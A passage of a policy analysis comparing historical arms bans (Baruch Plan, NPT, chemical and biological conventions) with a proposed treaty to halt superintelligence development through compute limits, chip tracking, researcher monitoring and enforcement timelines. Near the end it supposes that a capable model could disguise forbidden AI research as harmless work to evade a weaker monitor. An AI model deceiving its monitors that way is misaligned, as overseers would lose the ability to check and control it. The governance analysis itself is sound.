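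At the end of December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because it could not work without Soviet consent. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test and much sooner than Groves had expected.

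The Baruch Plan is the clearest historical case of a ban failing because one party would have kept its advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. But the plan might well have failed anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the American government would probably have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival.

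The argument over the veto may not have mattered. Wallace noted that if a country broke the treaty, the others could still go to war with it, whatever the voting rules were. The real sanction was the strength of the other states, and the Authority's charter could do little to change that.

The UN commission closed in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than creating a single powerful monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main example of partial enforcement.

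### Nuclear inspections and air strikes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. These five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they can use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under IAEA inspection.

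Members declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for particles that can reveal undeclared enrichment. The agency has no weapons or police. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can refer it to the Security Council, where any of the five countries allowed nuclear weapons can veto a response.

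Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

The permitted nuclear arsenals have helped a little with enforcement. Countries such as Germany and Japan have less reason to build a bomb because the United States promises to defend them with its nuclear weapons. The IAEA has also borrowed weapons experts from nuclear states when it needed to understand a bomb program. But its routine accounting for uranium and plutonium doesn't require any country to have a bomb.

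Some governments have used force when they didn't trust the inspections. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, although Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq then pursued enrichment in a larger, secret program, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the IAEA responded by seeking wider access, including to places that governments had not declared.

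Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, and after the invasion the coalition didn't find one either. An enforcer can therefore start a war over a violation that never happened, either by mistake or because it has other reasons to fight.

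Iran is the latest case. In 2015 it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90 percent. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports an IAEA estimate that the stockpile, if enriched further, could supply up to ten weapons. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined. Both attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

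The strikes seem to have stopped work at the damaged sites. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild them. But he had earlier said that almost all of the enriched uranium probably survived the 2025 bombing, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Ядерные объекты Ирана посетили инспекторы МАГАТЭ*, and inspectors no longer know where it is. They have visited some undamaged facilities but none of the bombed sites.

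The attacks also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and still don't know exactly where it is.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's other conditions were met. He suspected that the agency wanted to learn how well the American weapons had worked. Three days later, Grossi said he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي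 الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Force probably set the program back, but it also left outsiders knowing less about it.

None of these attacks used a nuclear weapon. The attackers needed good intelligence, aircraft, conventional bombs and, in one case, software. But they could attack partly because Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. No one has tried a similar attack on North Korea since it got the bomb. Some strategists now propose threatening rival AI projects with sabotage, but if the rival were China or the United States, it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

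### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every member. Each must give up its chemical weapons and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each may keep up to one metric ton in total of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment. An exemption like this lets governments prepare a defense without keeping an arsenal.

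Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, most of them Russian or American, and inspectors have verified that all of them were destroyed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the original deadline of 2007. The convention is probably the best example of powerful countries giving up an entire class of weapons under inspection.

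Chemical weapons were also relatively easy to give up. Gas drifts with the wind, trained soldiers can protect themselves against it, and the two countries with the largest stockpiles still had thousands of nuclear warheads. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would give up much more by accepting a ban.

The convention has not stopped all chemical attacks. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and it handed over about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of one of the investigations, and the other members of the convention waited until 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Britain blames Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, which Russia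 denies. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but no government is known to have done so.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire category of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, violated it on a huge scale.

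Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical company. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the plant, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Much of the truth came out only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

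The United States had ended its own offensive biological program in 1969, but some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have revealed the Soviet program, or at least made it smaller, and might have reassured Soviet officials who wrongly believed the American program had continued. Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing biodefense work and company secrets.

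### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning is restrained mostly by national laws and professional norms, and there are no international cloning inspectors. The UN adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding, and many countries voted against it or abstained. The United States has no federal law that specifically bans reproductive cloning, although several states ban it.

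Cloning science has continued to advance. Researchers in the United States derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. But no claim of a cloned baby has been proven, including one made in 2002 by a company linked to a religious movement. A scientist who tried to clone a baby would risk prison in many countries and would probably lose funding and colleagues almost anywhere.

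Professional norms don't stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, despite a broad scientific consensus against this. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the children were born. Human cloning also has few potential customers, because people who want children usually have safer options.

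The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who may keep the technology | Who inspects | Who can punish | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | The new Authority; the United States during the transition | The Authority | The UN, without a veto | The Soviet Union refused, and an arms race followed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states keep weapons; others may use nuclear energy | The IAEA | The Security Council, where the same five have vetoes; some states act alone | Nine states now have the bomb; attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran |
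| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nobody keeps weapons; members may keep small amounts for protection and research | The OPCW | Members can suspend rights or refer a case to the UN | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria cheated, and Britain accuses Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody keeps weapons; members may do defensive research | Nobody | The Security Council, after a complaint | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret program |
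| Restraint on human reproductive cloning | Nobody, where national law forbids it; some countries allow research on embryos | National regulators, in some countries | National courts, funders and employers | No confirmed birth |

These cases count against the claim that an enforcer must hold what it forbids. The OPCW has no chemical weapons, and the IAEA has no nuclear weapons. States that used force to uphold the nuclear ban did so with non-nuclear weapons. But the cases support the weaker claim that enforcement depends on unequal power. Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked, while the Soviet Union faced no comparable punishment for its biological weapons. None of these arrangements has forced a great power to comply.

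### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book uses nuclear technology as its main example of successful restraint. Its page *Can a technology really be stopped?* points out that private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy might be. It adds that the United States regulates dozens of less dangerous activities, and that every state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. Another page on the site argues that an AI ban wouldn't have to be more invasive for ordinary people than controls on nuclear weapons technology, if governments act soon.

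Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the limits of the IAEA model. She still finds the comparison valuable, partly because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is a useful warning. That is a good reason to study the history, but it doesn't show that a ban would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that lists precedents for each article, similarly cautions that precedents show that governments can adopt such measures, but not that the measures will achieve their purpose.

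One difference is that nuclear weapons programs are easier to detect. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves radioactive traces, while a data center that trains a forbidden model can look much like one that runs a bank's software. Zaidi and Dafoe think that nuclear developments are also easier to verify from outside, because other countries can detect bomb tests and missile deployments. But Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who argues that inspectors could make verifying an AI ban no harder than the nuclear verification they have already handled. They would have to focus on chips, and governments would have to develop the methods in advance.

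Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued about whether AI chips are distinctive enough to regulate. One called them "omni-use" because they are optimized versions of something billions of people already own. Another replied that the law often draws arbitrary lines, such as an American food standard that allows three rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter but not four. A third expected chipmakers to design products just below any limit, which would push regulators to cover more and more ordinary computers. The second reader is probably right about current hardware, since the best AI chips are far better than gaming cards at training large models, but the third reader's worry becomes more serious as ordinary chips improve.

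Inspections of AI could also reveal much more than inspections of uranium enrichment plants, which show little about a country's other industries or its army. A large data center may serve hospitals, banks, software companies and the armed forces, so a government has more to lose by letting a rival's inspectors in.

AI is also worth much more commercially than early nuclear technology was. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was unclear, whereas private companies lead AI development and already sell AI products around the world. The website's answer is that a ban could leave current chatbots and medical AI in place, and that nobody would profit from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Like Miotti's appeal to shared danger, the second point persuades only people who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable.

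AI may also differ from nuclear weapons in its military value. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were already vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If AI creates no comparable balance, the leading country has less reason to stop and other countries have less reason to accept being behind.

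A late ban on AI is much harder to enforce because trained models can be copied. Soviet spies stole important secrets from the American bomb project, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Iran's missing 440 kilograms of enriched uranium could supply only about ten bombs. A stolen AI model can be copied any number of times, although each copy needs chips to run. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz mentions, favor controlling chips but concede that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

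Understanding the danger of AI may be necessary for a ban, but it wouldn't settle who had to disarm first. Many critics say that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. The website accepts this and attributes the failure to act to people not understanding the threat. But the delegates of 1946 had all seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and they still couldn't agree.

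The most important difference could be the effect of a single violation. The nuclear treaty survived North Korea's bomb, and the biological treaty survived nearly two decades of Soviet cheating. Baruch assumed that no country would start a war with only one bomb, so a successful cheater would still have needed time to build an arsenal. A single uncontrollable superintelligence might leave the enforcer no time to respond. An AI ban would have to prevent every violation that reached the dangerous level, even if its limit were set well below that level, and none of the three treaties has met that standard.

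## Finding violations, and how much watching that takes

An enforcer can stop only the violations it detects. The most detailed plan for detecting them is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical agency to keep records and coordinate inspections.

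The authors would rather limit AI systems' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, so they propose limiting compute and trying to prevent workarounds.

### What the treaty would allow

Developers could do training runs of up to 10^22 operations without telling anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report their plans and give the agency's staff access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, anywhere in the world. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

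The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and some existing models already exceed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the paper counts between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty would let people keep using them but would cap further training at 10^23 operations.

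Under the treaty, officials would presume that an unauthorized run above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent. Baruch wanted a monopoly on dangerous atomic plants for much the same reason, but the treaty uses numerical limits instead of a monopoly.

The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners of larger clusters could keep their chips but might have to move them to an approved data center and use them remotely. Chips in different places would still count as one cluster if their owner networked them to work together.

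With 16 chips, which it may legally own, a small company could secretly cross the lower line of 10^22 operations within weeks, but it would need years to cross the upper line of 10^24. At the working speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would reach the lower line in about 18 days and the upper line in about five years. The draft treaty assumes faster, less precise arithmetic, which cuts these times to 7.3 days and two years.

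### Finding the chips

Large clusters are the easiest to find, and finding them is most urgent because they can reach the limits quickly. The treaty would therefore have governments register clusters by size, largest first. The times in this table assume each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The deadlines and methods come from the treaty's appendix on locating chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Deadline to register | Useful ways to find them |
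|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Day 100 | Interviews, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reports, payments to owners, sting operations |
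| 1 | 9½ months | 79 years | Never | None |

An H100 draws 700 watts. Ten thousand of them use 7 megawatts before cooling, which requires heavy electrical equipment and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Someone might try to hide a data center inside another building that uses a lot of power, so inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, and satellites would not detect them. The authors expect to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100.

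New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center, and the coalition could halt production anywhere it couldn't track the chips.

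Old chips are a bigger problem, because smugglers have already hidden many of them. The draft treaty roughly estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. A secret project with 1,000 of these chips, 1 percent of the lower figure, could reach the prohibited limit in a month.

The hardest violator to catch would be a government that helped to hide its own chips. Each side would rely on its own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers. Members would have to offer those whistleblowers asylum. A member could also ask for a surprise inspection. Inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours, and no country would have more than 20 inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The treaty would also allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military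 data centers. That makes it easier for governments to sign, but a government would be most likely to cheat at those sites.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data center still need to know what it is running. Under the treaty, they could use cameras and measure the site's power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare every job, and inspectors could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

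One promising check is to inspect the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow connections would prevent large training runs while still letting people use existing models. Inspectors could confirm that the connections are slow without reading anyone's messages.

Checking what people do with a finished model is much harder. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models could do little to advance research toward superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If a model can do useful AI research by itself, just running it might violate the ban. Inspectors would then need to know what the model was working on, and the authors warn that this monitoring might eventually become impossible.

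### Tools that are not ready

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers were particularly concerned with automated AI development, the kind of activity that inspectors would find hardest to monitor.

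The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not ask for a stop or a pause. A company gives up little by supporting tools that someone else might build later. But the letter is good evidence that the tools are missing, since many of the signers work on the systems that inspectors would have to monitor.

One missing tool is a secure chip that can report its location and its work. Until such chips exist, verification depends on people in the building. The paper proposing the treaty cites a 2024 estimate that a version able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that estimate, the paper reports no significant progress and says the same estimate still applies. Weaker versions might take only months, but owners could refuse to install the software,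 and a government could probably defeat it.

A second proposal relies on similar tools. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China follow the group's recommended Plan A, delaying superintelligence until 2040 instead of banning it indefinitely. In a write-up of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that owners could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman says that many essential systems do not exist yet, according to the plan's own assessment of verification. He adds that each side would still have to trust the equipment, the inspectors and the other side's first declaration of what it owns.

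Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the United States and China could each be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were at sites it could audit. That may not be enough for a ban. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and hides 1.5 percent of them. The 15,000 hidden chips could perform 10^24 operations in about two days. This might not matter much under Plan A, because open projects could keep advancing and a secret one would be expected to fall behind them. Under a ban with a fixed limit, no open projects would stay ahead of the secret one, so the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total.

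### How the cluster shrinks

Even perfect tracking would become less useful as training methods improved. The draft treaty uses an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The size below which inspectors can ignore a cluster would have to fall at the same rate to maintain the same protection.

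If 16 chips is the right limit today and the yearly improvement is threefold, the right limit would be about five chips after one year and two after two years. The limit falls from 16 chips to one in ln 16 / ln *r* years, where *r* is the yearly improvement. That is about 2.5 years if *r* is 3 and 1.5 years if *r* is 6.

Nobody knows *r* very precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Going from 16 chips to one takes four halvings, so the limit could last from 20 to 56 months. Their estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and the abilities that matter for a ban may improve at a different rate.

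Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size could make the limit obsolete before the agency had time to lower it. But these estimates come from years when thousands of people worked on the problem openly and had plenty of chips for experiments, and progress would probably be much slower under a ban.

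The treaty's upper limit has the same problem, because Matthew Barnett expects that exact amount of compute to eventually be enough for human-level AI.

If research continued, monitoring would therefore have to spread toward ordinary computers. A single H100 still costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a handful of top gaming cards can match its raw speed, though not its memory or its ability to work closely with other chips. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would not be morally desirable anyway.

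Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives reasons not to worry about home computers yet. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models, and it used dedicated AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly.

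That estimate assumes today's methods, however. If they improve threefold every year, then in five years training a model as capable as today's best would take between 0.02 and 0.04 percent of those devices. That is still millions of machines with slow connections between them, so training on them would be very awkward. But criminals have secretly controlled millions of hacked computers before, so the number of machines needed would no longer be enough to rule it out.

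### Watching the researchers

The alternative is to stop the research. The draft treaty would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across many small sites. The agency would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

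Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would have to watch people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. They could also track where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The agency would keep a list of approved training techniques. If an inspector found an unfamiliar technique in the code for a medium-sized run, it would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

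The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview that many people with little effect on anyone else. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. How many people need watching depends on how hard the next discoveries are. If they require large experiments, it may be enough to watch the few thousand people with access to large clusters. The authors concede that developing a different approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

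They also point out that most researchers want a legal, paid career, so an end to funding and publication would discourage most of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center helped keep its nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. Encryption is a less encouraging precedent, because an idea published as software is very hard to take back. American export rules treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but by then PGP, an encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, had already spread around the world.

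A research ban would probably slow the shrinking of the cluster but not stop it. If it cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, one chip would match today's 16 after about 15 years instead of two and a half. That may still be too short, because the authors think the halt might have to last for decades.

### The civil-liberties objection

Some critics think even the early stages of this would go too far. One of them, thedavidsj, says he played a leading role in advising the U.S. government on export controls for AI chips. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he argues that inspectors can make sure uranium goes only into power plants without watching the people who use the electricity, but AI chips are general-purpose tools, so controlling them closely means intruding on everyone who uses them. He spent months looking for a technical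 method that would catch only the excessively risky uses and leave everyone else's privacy alone, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

The treaty's slow cables partly address his objection. They would stop large training runs, including harmless ones, but allow ordinary use, without revealing what anyone is doing. His objection is stronger against the treaty's other checks. Before approving a medium-sized training run, officials could inspect all of its data, which might include medical or banking records, though the treaty would require safeguards against copying. If running a finished model became dangerous, inspectors would have to look at how people used it, which is the intrusion he fears.

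An Astral Codex Ten essay defends Plan A by comparing the plan's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, but most other people hardly notice. The essay also lists rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026. Chipmakers must check their customers' identities and the security of the places where the chips will go, but few people said these rules created a surveillance state.

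According to the same essay, the ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning and sniffer dogs at airports. Enforcing an AI ban today might be more like controlling Xanax, because a few large companies make AI chips in factories that everyone knows about. If someone found a way to train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, enforcement would look more like the war on cocaine, except that there might be nothing to intercept at a border.

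A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested exempting anything that could plausibly run from a normal household outlet, a limit that many hobbyists might accept. An American outlet can power about two H100s. At a threefold improvement every year, the treaty's 16-chip allowance would shrink to two chips in just under two years.

The website If Anyone Builds It openly accepts a loss of freedom. It proposes a research ban and a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s, arguing that a limit set too low hampers a few people's projects, while one set too high kills everyone. But the same reasoning supports a limit of four chips, or one. A stricter limit also gains little time. At a threefold yearly rate of progress, cutting the limit from 16 chips to eight offsets less than eight months of progress.

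The draft treaty's answer is that acting early keeps the monitoring narrow. If governments stop large training runs and the related research before a dangerous system exists, they can concentrate on data centers, chip factories and a fairly small number of researchers. If they wait, there will be more chips to find and perhaps secret government facilities. They may also have to monitor everyone who runs a powerful model. This is a good argument for starting any ban early, but it is less reassuring about the later years, because the monitoring stays narrow only as long as the research ban works.

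### Whether inspectors need advanced AI

Most of this work does not require the technology the treaty would ban. Inspectors can use sales records, satellite images and visits to find chips. They can check a declared training job by rerunning part of it, if they have enough time and access to the same kind of chips. Existing AI could help them search code or financial records, but it would not have to be better than the AI a violator was building.

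The main exception is watching what a very capable model does. AI companies already use automated systems to look for customers who want help with biological weapons, and it is unclear whether this would become less reliable as models improved. A model that could do original AI research might disguise forbidden work as something harmless, and a much weaker monitor might miss it. Inspectors might then need an AI about as capable as the one they were watching. A ban that came before such models existed could avoid this problem.

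Even an early ban would give the enforcer an advantage in knowledge. The agency would need experts who understood the forbidden research well enough to recognize it, and governments would have to report to it any restricted discoveries people made by accident. This comes close to Baruch's view that the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge. The draft treaty requires the agency to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Taken literally, this requirement covers the accidental discoveries, so the two governments would hold a collection of ideas that nobody else could legally publish. That would give them a head start if they decided to build a superintelligence, even though they wouldn't need one to detect violations.

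## Stopping a violator in time

An enforcer has to find a forbidden project, decide what to do about it and then do it, all before the violator finishes:

time to find + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to build a dangerous system after starting the project. Nuclear negotiators use the same idea. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb, which would give other governments a year to respond.

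### How much time there is

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so this example uses the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025, about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 145 days to reach that total, and 10,000 would need about four years.

Suppose a hidden training run on 100,000 chips takes 145 days. If inspectors take 60 days to notice it, governments take 30 days to agree on a response, and the response takes 14 days, they stop the run after 104 days, 41 days before it would finish. If the governments take 90 days to agree, the total is 164 days, and the run finishes 19 days before anyone can stop it. Each day, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than three times what the draft treaty would allow for a complete training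 run.

Better algorithms shorten the breakout time even if the violator gets no more chips. This table uses the earlier estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16 days | 5 months |
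| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5 days | 54 days |

Within four months, the 104-day response would be too slow to stop a violator with 100,000 chips, and in about two and a half years it would be too slow to stop one with 10,000. A ban on research would delay this, though nobody knows by how much.

A stolen model shortens the breakout time much more suddenly. If a thief takes a system that needs only another 10^25 operations to become dangerous, 10,000 chips can finish training it in about a month instead of four years. If the system is already dangerous, the thief only has to copy and run it. In their April 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to.

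The enforcer has more time when it already knows where the chips are. If a government expelled inspectors from a registered data center, the enforcer would know within a day, and almost all of the 145 days would remain. Building a new data center of that size also takes many months, and satellite images might reveal the construction before training began.

Governments can still respond too slowly. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. A violator with 10,000 chips could have finished the example run by then. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed sanctions in four days, because nobody could doubt what had happened. But the American-led coalition didn't start bombing until 168 days after the invasion, too late to stop a run on 100,000 chips. That comparison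 is somewhat unfair to the enforcer, because moving an army to Saudi Arabia takes much longer than preparing to hit a few buildings. The four years of argument over Natanz are more worrying, because a suspicious data center would probably leave room for argument too.

### Export controls and sanctions

The means of stopping a violator differ in force and speed, and in who can use them.

| Means | Who can use it | Against a company | Against a small state | Against a great power |
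|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Effective but slow | Effective if it has few chips already | Slow it down |
| Sanctions | Large economies, preferably together | Can bankrupt it | Painful, but rarely quick | Weak |
| Sabotage | States with capable intelligence services | Unnecessary if its own government cooperates | Can buy time | Can buy time, but invites retaliation |
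| Military strikes | States with long-range weapons | Relevant only if another state protects it | Can destroy known sites | Risk nuclear war |

A company is the easiest violator to stop if its own government wants to stop it, because doing so can take less than a day. If its government protects it, the enforcer has to deal with that government.

Export controls are mostly useful before a violation, because they lengthen a potential violator's breakout time by keeping chips from it. They don't affect the chips it already has, so a state that owns 100,000 H100s can complete the example run without buying more. Export controls would hurt that state later, as its chips failed or became obsolete.

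China can make its own AI chips, although they are worse than Nvidia's and it makes fewer of them. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, but it has also relaxed the rules several times. For example, it decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips there under certain conditions (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A government may enforce export controls poorly if it wants its companies to keep their customers, even when no one else could enforce them.

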